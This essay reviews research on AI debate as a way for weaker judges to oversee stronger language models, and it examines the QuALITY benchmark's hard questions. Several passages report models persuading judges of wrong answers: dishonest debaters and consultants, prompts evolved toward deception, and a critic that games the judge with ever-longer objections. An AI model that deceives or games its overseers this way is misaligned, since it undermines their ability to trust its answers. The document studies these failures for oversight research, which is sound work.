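In a debate between two copies of one model, one copy always wins, so making both more persuasive could push accuracy either way. To find out, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, with different numbers of drafts and rounds of self-criticism, and ran a tournament on 291 questions. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which the chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

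$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts had −60. These ratings imply that GPT-4-Turbo has a 76% chance of winning a debate between them, averaged over the two ways of assigning the answers to the debaters.

Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive with the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The researchers then had each debater argue against itself on 400 other questions. Judges were more accurate with the higher-rated debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* takes its title from this result, which supports Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for these stories.

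The link between persuasiveness and judge accuracy is weaker support for training models to persuade. The choice of language model affected the ratings more than anything else, and a better model is presumably also better at finding evidence in a long story. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among the strongest debaters. The link also depended on a good match between the model that picked the drafts and the model that judged the debate. When the researchers used a different version of GPT-4 to pick the drafts, judges were less accurate and the link was less clear.

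A small test with people partly confirmed this. Human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. But their accuracy was almost the same for the two weaker debaters, rated 79 and −60, even though those ratings were further apart than the ratings of the better one and GPT-4-Turbo. People and models seem to find different things persuasive, so a rating from model judges is an unreliable guide to how much a debater helps a person.

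### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a judge needs the debaters' arguments or only their quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The debaters could only quote in one version, only argue in another, and do both in the third.

The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations. It was least accurate when it saw only arguments, which made lying easier. Adding prose to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the side with the wrong answer more. The three formats ranked in the same order in consultancy.

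This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' experiments, in which quotations helped human judges but the added arguments didn't. The settings were very different, since Parrish and colleagues' judges could also search the story, but together the results suggest that much of the benefit of debate on QuALITY comes from two opponents picking out the relevant lines. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly distinguishes retrieving evidence from checking an answer, and attributes some of the gains in hidden-passage experiments to retrieval.

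Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a transcript with prose more natural to read, and because this format is closer to how people use language models. They didn't repeat the test with human judges, but 81% of the 16 judges who filled in a survey reported relying mostly on the quotations.

Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer and labelled what had contributed to the error, often more than one thing per transcript. In debates, the most common fault was the honest side's poor choice of quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. Debaters left out decisive lines and often repeated quotations from earlier rounds instead of finding new ones. The researchers knew the right answer when they looked for missing lines, which made omissions easier for them to spot than for the debaters.

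Judges misread or overlooked something in 25% of the wrongly decided debates, and in 26% the honest side hadn't responded adequately to its opponent. Some of the remaining errors were due to the question itself. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a problem Michael and colleagues had also seen.

### Training a debater and a judge together

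Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes training Claude 2 to win debates, which changes the model itself instead of selecting among its drafts. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan reduced the debate to one argument per side. Neither debater saw the other's argument, so each could only anticipate the obvious objections.

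The debater learned by reinforcement learning. One model wrote both arguments. The judge, also a language model, then gave each answer a raw score, or logit, which determines how likely it is to choose that answer. If $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two logits, the rewards for the arguments were

$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad r_B = \ell_B - \ell_A.$$

If the judge favours answer A by two points (a probability of 88%), the argument for A earns +2 and the argument for B earns −2. The rewards didn't depend on which answer was correct. At first Radhakrishnan also rewarded general writing quality, but this proved unnecessary.

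The judge instead learned through supervised training to predict the gold label from a question and both arguments. A second, "blind" judge received the same training without the arguments, to show how much a judge could learn from the questions alone.

| Training steps | Judge with both arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The benefit of seeing the arguments grew from about 6 points to about 11. The blind judge didn't improve on the 500 test questions, so the judge that saw the arguments must have learned something about evaluating them.

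Later versions of the debater also beat earlier ones, and choosing the best of several drafts added to the effect of training. But stronger debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited ability was the more likely reason. Each row of the table averages over debaters of different strengths, so the 4.6-point rise comes from training the judge, which needs questions with known answers. The rise isn't evidence that learning to win debates brings out the truth.

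When one debater was much stronger than the other, the judge's accuracy also depended heavily on whether the stronger one was arguing for the right answer. Training weakened this effect but did not come close to eliminating it.

### Learning from debates against itself

Arnesen and colleagues looked for the trend that Radhakrishnan had missed. They used a small open model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that could read a whole story. They first trained it to imitate debate speeches by GPT-4-Turbo and by the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study. Then they had it debate against itself and trained it on the verdicts.

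The researchers also trained the judge, because an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo had sided with their consultants 72% of the time even before the consultants had any consultancy training. They taught it to predict the verdicts and confidence of the human judges in the two earlier studies, then froze it and never trained it on the new debaters' speeches.

#### How the self-play worked

Each debate had two rounds. At each of its turns, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. This produced four complete transcripts and three pairs of speeches to compare, one from the first round and two from the second. A speech's score was the judge's final confidence in the debater's side, averaged over the transcripts that contained the speech.

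Suppose the two transcripts that follow one opening speech end with 90% and 70% confidence, and the two that follow its alternative end with 70% and 50%. The openings score 0.8 and 0.6. In the usual form of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, only the order would count. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, setting the target probability of preferring the first speech to

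$$\sigma\bigl(7\,(0.8-0.6)\bigr) \approx 0.80,$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. With scores of 0.61 and 0.59, the target would be about 0.53, so the model learns little from near-ties. The four-way branching gave three pairs per debate, and the model trained on each of the 1,252 questions from both sides, for 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

#### A gain of four points

The final model beat the version trained only to imitate speeches in 82.5% of their debates. Judge accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, a gain that Shah and colleagues call modest. This was the first time that training models to win debates, without showing them the right answers, had clearly made a judge more accurate.

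Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, which probably overstates the certainty. A four-point gain on 433 questions is about 17 questions. Even if the judge had switched from wrong to right on all 17 and from right to wrong on none, a simple before-and-after test would give a p-value above one in a hundred thousand. The reported test presumably combines many debates on the same questions, which provides weaker evidence of how the model would do on new ones.

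Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time at first and about half the time by the end, but its accuracy did not improve. Because the judge initially rejected most of their answers, its accuracy could have risen with the consultants' win rate. This makes the test fairer than one with a judge that accepts nearly every answer.

After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words. Consultants quoted 70% less, although this varied a lot, and by the end 98% of the quotations in their second speech were repeats from the first. The debaters' new skills also worked on a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 across successive versions of the model, compared with only 0.51 for consultants, so the consultants may have been learning the quirks of one particular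 judge.

#### Three kinds of consultancy

To find out where the advantage of debate comes from, Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger baselines to ordinary consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers combine the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The table shows accuracy averaged over all of training, both overall and separately for questions the debater itself would have answered correctly or incorrectly.

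| Format | All questions | Debater would pick the right answer | Debater would pick the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, close to the 10 points that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found with human judges. But 7 of the 9 points did not require the two sides to respond to each other. Hearing a case for each answer added 4 points, and reading the cases side by side added another 3.

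For the last two columns, the researchers asked the version of the model from before self-play which answer it would rather defend. It chose correctly 66% of the time. They call the questions it got wrong "hard", meaning hard for this one small model, though all the questions already come from QuALITY's official hard subset.

The 2-point advantage of debate over double consultancy comes almost entirely from the questions that the debater model got wrong when answering by itself. There are only about 147 of these, so the 3.7-point difference on them is uncertain. If it is real, debate helps most on questions where the debaters would be least reliable as advisers. The judge was also right more often overall (77%) than the debater would have been by choosing an answer itself (66%). This gap is less surprising given that the judge was a much more capable model that lacked only the story, and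 the debater had not been trained to answer questions.

### Do the models need to answer each other?

In the experiments with people, debate helped in 2023 but not in 2022, possibly because judges could no longer look things up or because debaters had to defend their claims against an opponent. The experiments with models support the first explanation over the second, at least for model debaters and judges.

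Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate model for one-round debates, in which neither side can reply to the other, and the judge was as accurate as with two rounds. Khan and colleagues had earlier tested debates of up to six rounds. GPT-4-Turbo judged about as well after one or two rounds as after more, and weaker judges became less accurate as the debate went on. They still used three rounds so that debaters could attack and defend. In consultancy, by contrast, more rounds of questions helped, as the model judge became less inclined to agree with the consultant.

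A one-round debate and a double consultancy look identical to the judge. They differ only in training, where the debater had to beat an opposing speech and the consultant had to convince the judge without an opponent. From the middle of training onwards, the judge was more accurate with the debaters, and the difference was significant at every stage but the last. An opponent may help by shaping what a model learns, even if the judge gains nothing from the debaters' replies to each other. An unsupported claim is more likely to persuade a judge who has no better-supported speech to compare it with.

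*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found the same in 2026 on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The critic's first assessment provided nearly all of the benefit, as long as the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims.

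Replies may still be useful to people. In Khan and colleagues' error analysis, a weak response to the opponent contributed to about a quarter of the human judges' mistakes in debate. Many of the 2024 models' replies were also poor. In one of Arnesen and colleagues' published debates, about why a family is travelling together, both debaters use almost the same sentence to accuse each other of misinterpreting a character's words, so a judge would learn little from the exchange.

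### Evolving the instructions

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* examines whether training a model to win debates generalizes better than training it to help the judge find the truth. Its method, DebateQD, improves the instructions that tell the model how to argue, without changing the model itself.

The researchers began with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Some were instructions to use logical deduction, while others were as crude as "You're god" or "You lie". In each of 20 generations, the researchers tested the prompts against each other in debates, dropped the worse half of each family, and had a language model write new variants of the rest. In one family, of deliberately inept prompts, they kept the losers instead to check that the selection worked.

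They ran this process with two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt's rating rose when it won debates, whether it defended the right or the wrong answer. Under the truth goal, the two opposing prompts formed a team, and their shared rating rose when the judge chose the right answer. The debate format was the same in both cases.

The researchers then compared accuracy on the questions used during evolution with accuracy on new ones. Accuracy dropped less under the persuasion goal than under the truth goal in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, with a difference of up to 13.94 percentage points. The persuasion goal helped most with the smallest model and with very few questions. The truth goal had a slight advantage with the 32-billion-parameter model and 100 questions.

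Prompts whose scores drop less on new questions don't necessarily perform better on them. Suppose one set of prompts scores 90% on old questions and 70% on new ones, and another scores 75% and 70%. The second set's score drops much less, but both sets are equally useful on a new story. Prompts evolved for truth often scored higher on the old questions, which partly explains their larger drops. On new questions, prompts evolved for persuasion frequently matched or beat them, but less consistently than the headline figure suggests.

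With three or five questions, a few easy ones in the test set could also produce a large difference. The researchers calculated the uncertainty by resampling from the top 15 prompts, which doesn't seem to account for chance in which questions they drew.

The study also reproduces Khan and colleagues' main finding. In one run with the smallest model and ten questions, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate judgements on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. But this includes the inept prompts, which researchers evolved to be bad. These will score poorly on both measures, making the correlation look stronger than it would be among serious debaters.

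In one run, the goal of persuasion also ended up favoring deception. Logical prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The researchers advise against using persuasion as the only goal.

### When training goes further

The training on QuALITY was light by current standards. Radhakrishnan reports results after 50 steps, and Arnesen and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters added to a small model. Neither study shows what happens when a capable model trains long enough to find the judge's weaknesses.

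In 2026, Kenton and colleagues studied this using mathematics problems, with one model writing a solution and a critic arguing against it. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Khan and colleagues had found that their judges also favored longer arguments, and had removed this bias with a word limit. Kenton and colleagues did the same, limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. With the limit, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than when the model trained without a critic.

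Their results also suggest that replies may be useful during training, despite the finding that they don't improve verdicts on finished transcripts. The model learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

Model judges have remained unreliable even as models have improved. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific claims, with less capable models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people outscored every model judge on the same transcripts. Carro and colleagues' human judges also gained from debate more consistently than the models did, though they started from a much lower accuracy and so had more room to improve.

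## What does the filter select besides difficulty?

A question enters the official hard subset when at least three of five readers, each given 45 seconds, miss the gold label. Ideally they miss it because that isn't long enough to find the answer. But they can also miss it because the label is wrong or no better than another option, because a wrong option is tempting, or because they guess badly. Questions with any of these problems are more likely to end up in the hard subset than in the easy one, so debate researchers who use the hard subset get them along with the difficult questions.

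### Doubtful answers

Careful readers expressed doubts about whether a question was answerable and unambiguous in 7.2% of their ratings of hard questions and 4.9% of their ratings of easy ones. The gap is only 2.3 percentage points, but it makes such doubts about 50% more common for hard questions.

The gap was larger when Pang and colleagues tested 367 questions on new readers. The majority answer matched the gold label on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. These percentages fit 18 mismatches among 165 hard questions and 6 among 202 easy ones. If the questions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 13 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because all the questions came from 20 texts.

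These figures measure disagreement, which can come from wrong labels or from readers' mistakes, and the votes don't distinguish the two. A question that is hard to answer in 45 seconds may also be hard for someone who has read the whole story, so the new readers may get it wrong even when the label is right.

Wrong labels are probably still more common in the hard subset. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 questions have a wrong gold label, and that hurried readers choose that label a quarter of the time, as they would by guessing. About 27 of the 30 would then count as hard and 3 as easy. With 500 questions in each half, 5.4% of the hard questions would have a wrong label, compared with 0.6% of the easy ones. The figure of 30 is invented, but the nine-to-one ratio follows from the voting rule.

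Asking readers whether a question is clear doesn't catch most of these cases. The new readers rated questions answerable and unambiguous 98.5% of the time. That percentage presumably covers the 1,101 individual ratings, since no whole number of questions out of 367 gives it, so about 17 ratings were negative. At least two of the three readers chose something other than the gold label on each of the 24 mismatched questions, for a total of at least 48 such answers. Even if every negative rating accompanied one of these answers, most of the answers came from readers who saw nothing wrong with the question.

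### What the 89% measures

The 89.1% is the accuracy of the three new readers' majority vote, but later researchers often cite it as if it were the accuracy of an individual reader. Michael and colleagues describe it as the accuracy that untimed validators reached, and Khan and colleagues as the accuracy of annotators with access to the text.

Pang and colleagues don't report how often these readers were right individually. If every hard question were equally difficult and the readers made mistakes independently, an individual accuracy of $q$ would give a majority accuracy of

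$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q).$$

This equals 0.891 when $q$ is about 0.80, so a typical reader would have answered only about four in five hard questions correctly. If the readers tended to make the same mistakes, individual accuracy would be closer to 89%. It could be slightly higher, since one reader may have chosen the gold label on some questions where the majority didn't. The original annotators agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time, but that figure covers both easy and hard questions, and their votes helped decide the label.

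Khan and colleagues are probably right to treat 89% as a lower bound for their stricter selection. Their judges also choose between two options, while Pang and colleagues' readers had four, which gave them more ways to be wrong. But the 89% isn't directly comparable with a debate judge's score, because a lone judge doesn't have two other readers to outvote a careless mistake.

### Questions with fewer clues

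Hard questions are also harder to answer without the text. The best model that Pang and colleagues trained without the texts scored 38.2% on the hard test questions and 43.3% on the full test set, which implies a gap of about 10 points between easy and hard questions. The gap was smaller on the development set, where the same model scored 39.2% on hard questions and 41.4% overall. That implies about 44% on easy questions, or 4 to 5 points higher than on hard ones.

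A version of this model trained only on RACE, the collection of school exam questions, had never seen a QuALITY question, so it could use only general clues to what a right answer looks like. On the test set it got about 43% of the easy questions right but only 30.0% of the hard ones, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Further training on QuALITY raised its score on the hard questions to 38.2%, so the hard questions do contain clues, but a model mostly has to learn them from QuALITY itself.

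Pang and colleagues measured a shortage of helpful surface clues in the hard questions. Their model scores don't show that these questions are generally misleading, with a wrong option that looks better than the right one. If surface clues favored wrong options, a model that relied on them would score below the 25% expected from guessing, and the better models all scored above it.

The voting rule nevertheless probably makes misleading questions overrepresented. If hurried readers can only guess, a question has a 90% chance of counting as hard. If a tempting wrong option leaves only one reader in ten choosing the gold label, the chance is 99%. Some of these questions probably suit debate well, since the dishonest side has something plausible to defend. In others, the option marked wrong may be tempting because it isn't actually wrong.

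Even before the filter, word overlap with the text was a weak clue to the right answer. Choosing the option with the largest proportion of its words in the text is correct only 26.6% of the time over the whole dataset. A hurried reader who searches the text for words from the options will often find words from the wrong options too.

### More science fiction

The difference between genres is much larger than the differences in clarity.

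| Source | Questions | Hard | Share that is hard | Share of the hard subset | Share of the easy subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 5,038 | 2,757 | 54.7% | 82.1% | 67.5% |
| *Slate* | 1,156 | 461 | 39.9% | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Miscellaneous non-fiction | 543 | 142 | 26.2% | 4.2% | 11.9% |

A question about a Gutenberg story is twice as likely to be hard as one about the miscellaneous non-fiction. That group has only 30 texts, so a few unusual ones could affect its percentage of hard questions. But the three sources rank in the same order by that percentage in the training, development and test sets, which share no texts.

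Pang and colleagues don't explain the difference. *Slate* articles are shorter than the stories, so a reader can skim a larger share of an article in 40 seconds. Non-fiction also tends to state its main points outright, and a reader may already know something about the subject. Fiction gives question writers more hidden motives and reversals to ask about. Any of these could be the cause. Comparing stories with articles of the same length would isolate the effect of length.

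Genre could also distort other comparisons between hard and easy questions, but it can't explain much of the gap in the no-text scores. The easy subset contains more non-fiction, and a model without the text might do better on non-fiction because it knows some of the facts. But Gutenberg's share of the two subsets differs by 14.6 points, so even if a model scored 10 points higher on non-fiction than on fiction, the mix of genres would produce a gap of only 1.5 points.

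Michael et al. and Khan et al. avoid the imbalance by using only science fiction from Project Gutenberg. Researchers who use the whole official subset still get mostly fiction, but a minority of the questions are about real people and events that a judge may have heard of.

### Much the same kinds of question

The filter hardly changes the mix of questions by their first question word. "What" questions are hard 52% of the time, "why" questions 50% and "who" questions 47%. The largest share, 60%, belongs to questions that ask how many or how long, such as how many caves two characters had travelled through before a crash. That seems odd, as a number ought to be easy to search for. But there are only 126 such questions, and differences as large as those among the ten categories would arise by chance about one time in seven. (The published counts also add up to 3,418 hard questions, 58 more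 than the official total, so differences of a point or two mean nothing.)

Pang and colleagues also sorted 500 random questions by the kind of reasoning they require. A question could belong to several categories. Two researchers classified each question and settled disagreements by discussion. They hadn't read the full texts, so they sometimes had to guess what a question required.

| What the question requires | Hard (of 251) | Easy (of 249) |
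|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best description | 89 | 77 |
| Symbolism or interpretation | 76 | 63 |
| A cause or reason | 73 | 83 |
| How something happened | 25 | 19 |
| Finding the option that does *not* fit | 13 | 6 |
| A relationship between characters | 12 | 7 |
| Identifying a person | 11 | 17 |
| Finishing a phrase | 3 | 12 |

In the other seven categories, the counts differ by at most two.

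Interpretation questions matter most for debate because they are about a story's tone, its irony or what will happen next, and careful readers can reasonably disagree on the answers. They make up 30% of the hard questions and 25% of the easy ones. The standard error of that 5-point difference is about 4 points, so the filter may have only a small effect on the share of interpretation questions, or none.

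The clearest difference is that questions asking the reader to finish a phrase are rarer among the hard questions. With 15 categories to compare, though, one difference of this size isn't very surprising. Questions that ask for the option that doesn't fit are about twice as common in the hard sample, but the counts are only 13 and 6. Hurried readers might well get these questions wrong, because they have to check several options instead of finding one. The questions could also be awkward to debate, because the honest side has to show that something is missing from the story, which a quotation can't do.

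### Luck, and readers who improved

Five votes give only a rough estimate of how difficult a question is, so luck puts some questions in the wrong half. The chance that a question counts as hard when 60% of hurried readers could answer it is

$$0.4^5 + 5(0.6)(0.4)^4 + 10(0.6)^2(0.4)^3 = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 \approx 0.32.$$

The chance that a question counts as easy when hurried readers can only guess is

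$$10(0.25)^3(0.75)^2 + 5(0.25)^4(0.75) + (0.25)^5 = 0.088 + 0.015 + 0.001 \approx 0.10.$$

Nobody has measured how many questions of each sort the dataset contains, so these probabilities don't give the number of misplaced questions.

The nearly even split between hard and easy questions doesn't help to estimate that number. If all the questions were equally difficult, and every hurried reader had a 48.2% chance of getting any of them right (the average that Pang and colleagues observed), the rule would still classify 53% of the questions as hard, close to the real share of 49.9%. The evidence that the label reflects more than luck is that the two halves differ in genre, no-text scores and accuracy among new readers, which luck alone would not cause.

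A stricter rule would reduce the effect of luck. If a question counted as hard only when at most one hurried reader answered it correctly, the chance of including a question that each reader has a 60% chance of getting right would fall from 32% to 9%. But the chance of including a question on which readers can only guess would also fall, from 90% to 63%.

The standard for a hard question also rose during the project. Hurried readers answered 39.5% of the writers' questions correctly in the first round and 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues think these readers probably developed better ways of searching. The researchers also dismissed inaccurate readers, mostly after the first two rounds, and raised the pay slightly after the first. Meanwhile, the writers received feedback and bonuses meant to make their questions harder. If that worked, the rise in accuracy understates how much the readers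 improved.

This could have had a large effect on which questions count as hard. If each reader has a 39.5% chance of answering a question correctly, it is classified as hard 69% of the time, compared with 35% if the chance is 58.4%. Real rounds contained a mixture of questions, so the actual change may have been smaller. But readers were more practised at searching by the last round, so some of the hard questions from the first round would probably have been classified as easy by then.

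### What unanimity removes

Several debate studies try to remove doubtful questions by keeping only those on which every careful reader chose the gold label. The rule is weaker for training questions, which have three careful readers each, than for development questions, which have five. Khan and colleagues ran most of their tests with model judges on 400 questions, all from the training set.

Unanimity also removes good questions, because even careful readers sometimes slip. Suppose that 15% of the questions are disputed, with only 70% of careful readers choosing the gold label, and that a careful reader chooses it 97% of the time on the others. The rule then has these effects:

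| | Three readers | Five readers |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed questions that survive | 34% | 17% |
| Clear questions that survive | 91% | 86% |
| Disputed share of what remains | 6% | 3% |

The starting figures are invented, but they show what to expect. Requiring unanimity removes a large share of the disputed questions, but not all, and also removes some clear ones.

Khan and colleagues also require every careful reader to have rated the question clear. The average approval rate for hard questions is 92.8%. If ratings were independent, 80% of questions with three readers and 69% of those with five would pass. More would pass if the readers' doubts cluster on the same questions, as they probably do.

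Readers may disagree on a question because its writer made a mistake, or because the story supports two readings and one is somewhat better. A unanimity rule excludes both kinds of question. Debate might be most useful for the second kind, where each side has real evidence and the judge has to weigh it. Parrish and colleagues found questions of this kind in their two-turn study, which didn't require unanimity. Nobody has published a comparison of the questions that pass the rule with those that fail it, so we can only infer that the stricter hard sets contain fewer questions with two supported readings.

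Some interpretive questions survive the filter. In one of Michael and colleagues' debates, the question is what a reader understands about the opening scene of "The Avenger" by the end. The gold label is that Robert, though logical, feels emotional about killing Peter, and the wrong answer is that cold logic has won him over completely. The honest debater quoted a tear running down Robert's cheek, and the other quoted Robert describing himself as a being of logic who doesn't understand love or hate. The judge stopped after one round and chose the wrong answer.

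Readers can also agree unanimously on an answer that is only the least bad option. Pang and colleagues told annotators to choose the option closest to correct when they couldn't tell which one was right. Another of Michael and colleagues' questions asks for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in the story "Rx". In the story they are medicine and surgery, but the debate offered only "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", and the gold label is "Unknown". The question presumably passed the unanimity rule, and careful readers who couldn't find "medicine and surgery" among the options might well have settled for "Unknown".

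Studies that don't require unanimity have less protection against disputed labels. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* describes its questions as unambiguous, but apart from using the official hard label, it only excludes options with phrases such as "all of the". If new readers would dispute 10.9% of hard questions, a random set of ten has a 68% chance of containing at least one disputed question, and a set of three has a 29% chance. Some of these disputes wouldn't affect a debate, because the readers' preferred answer may be one of the two options left out. But a single bad label can affect a tenth of the score in a set of ten, or a third in a set of three.

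### Bad questions in the debates

Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the errors in debates between people (about 3 of 24) to bad questions, meaning that the question assumed something false or the stored answer was plainly wrong. Two errors involved slight differences in meaning, and in one the right answer required a large inference beyond the text. These categories can overlap, so such questions contributed to at most six errors, or about 4% of all the debates between people.

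The debaters' own opinions suggest a bigger problem. After each debate, they rated the stored answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). They gave a 3, meaning that either answer was arguable, 10% of the time, a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in 2%. If a judge has an even chance on the arguable questions and always misses those with a lower rating, the best possible accuracy is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10) - 0.01 - 0.02 = 0.92.$$

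Michael and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 92.5%, presumably because they worked from unrounded figures. Judges fell 16 points short of 100%, and by that estimate, faulty or arguable questions could account for 7.5 of those points.

The estimate of 7.5 points doesn't fit well with the error analysis's figure of at most 4%. One likely reason is that judges can find the stored answer even when it is wrong. Michael and colleagues asked judges to identify the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, and everyone knew how the dataset had been made. In the debate about "Rx", one debater first said that both answers were wrong, then argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. The judge put 60% on "Unknown", and the researchers counted this as correct. In a consultancy about another story, the judge at first favoured one option partly because it seemed too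 clever for the writer to have invented as a distractor.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses could put the real ceiling above 92.5%. Their two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between people. If no judge could exceed 92.5% accuracy, the chance of a perfect record over 36 debates would be about 6%. This is weak evidence, because the two were singled out for having the best records, and they may have received easier questions.

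Khan and colleagues' error analysis has no category for questions whose labelled answer is wrong, as you would expect after their stricter selection and their review of every question by hand. The questions still contributed to some errors. In 26% of the wrongly decided debates (about 15 of roughly 57), the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% (about 8) it was only implicit in the story. These categories can again overlap.

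The counts don't show how many questions were difficult in these ways. The test had only 47 questions, each judged about ten times in debates, so one question could account for all eight judgements in the "implicit" category. The labels also depend on the format. Consultancies used the same 47 questions, but Khan and colleagues attributed only about 5 of the roughly 104 consultancy errors to the difficulty of quoting and about 4 to an implicit answer. In most consultancy errors, the consultant never gave the judge the decisive evidence, which may have made the properties of the question harder to see.

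Several figures could serve as a ceiling for judge accuracy, and they measure different things.

| Accuracy | Whose answers | Questions | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.1% | Majority of three new readers with the text | Official hard subset | Four |
| About 92.5% | No one's; an estimate from debaters' ratings of the stored answers | Michael and colleagues' selection | Two |
| 92.5% | GPT-4-Turbo with the text | Khan and colleagues' selection | Two |
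| 95–98% | Up to six human debate judges per question, pooled | Khan and colleagues' 47 test questions | Two |

The two 92.5% figures match by coincidence. One is an estimate of the share of stored answers that are sound, and the other is a particular model's test score. The model could have missed questions whose stored answers are sound.

The pooled judgements are the best evidence about the strictest selection. People who had read the debates but never seen the stories together chose the gold label on all but one or two of the 47 questions. So at most two of those labels were impossible to recover from a debate, and 89% is clearly too low a ceiling for these questions. But agreement with the gold label doesn't prove that the label is true, as the judge who correctly answered "Unknown" showed.

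## What can these questions still test, given today's models?

The hard questions were hard for people in a hurry and for the models of 2021, which were poor at reading texts of this length. The best of those models got fewer than half of the hard test questions right. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo, with access to the whole story, got 92.5% of Khan and colleagues' questions right.

The earlier models had four options per question and GPT-4-Turbo had two, so the scores need converting. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. With $n$ options, its accuracy is

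$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}.$$

A score of 46% with four options means that $k$ is about 28%, and the same model would score about 64% with two options. For GPT-4-Turbo, $k$ is 85%. Khan and colleagues' stricter choice of questions explains part of the difference, but most of it is presumably due to better models.

GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations old, and a current model should find few of these questions hard if it can read the story. QuALITY's texts are also now short compared with others in use. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) tests systems on QuALITY alongside NarrativeQA, where the texts average 57,000 tokens, and ∞Bench, where they average 184,000. One of its baselines gives the model the full document, whereas many of Pang and colleagues' systems in 2021 had to work from 300-word excerpts.

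This mostly helps debate experiments. Debaters in 2024 often missed the line that would have settled a question, and better readers should miss it less often. But the experiment is now difficult only because the judge doesn't know the story, so researchers have to check that the judge doesn't already know it.

### Can the judge answer without the debate?

In 2024, naive judges generally could not answer these questions reliably. In Khan and colleagues' study, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%.

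The 48% comes from the main test's 47 questions. Its standard error is about 7 points, so the result is compatible with any true accuracy from about 34% to 62%. This rules out the possibility that the judge remembered most of the stories, but the judge may have remembered a few.

People scored 60% in Khan and colleagues' baseline, 10 points above chance, while nearly all judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment started within five points of even odds. These findings can be reconciled. Khan and colleagues' judges had to state at least 55% confidence in their chosen answer, so even a faint hunch counted as fully right or fully wrong. The baseline also rests on 480 judgements of only 24 questions, with 20 people per question, and people may well share the same hunches. If they do, a few questions where the shared hunch happened to be right could account for most of the extra 10 points.

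### Remembered stories

Most QuALITY stories are in the public domain and free to read online, so the training data of large models probably includes many of them. That doesn't mean a model can answer questions about them from memory.

Models remember famous books much better than obscure ones. *OWL* (2025) showed models passages from literature and asked them to name the work or fill in a missing character's name. The models often succeeded with *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but scored close to zero on less prominent works. A forgotten magazine story from the 1950s presumably belongs with the less prominent works.

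Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, asked more directly what it takes to teach a model the QuALITY texts. They used 265 of the texts and 4,609 questions, and added the title and author to each question so that a model would know which text it was about. Before any extra training, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 39.5% of the four-option questions correctly. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but models in 2021 scored slightly higher using only the questions and options, so the result isn't evidence that Llama 3 remembered the texts.

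Further training on the texts themselves taught the model little. Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo pick out the people, places and ideas in each text and write new passages about how they were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million tokens of synthetic text. Training on the synthetic text improved the model 80% as much as having the sources available when answering.

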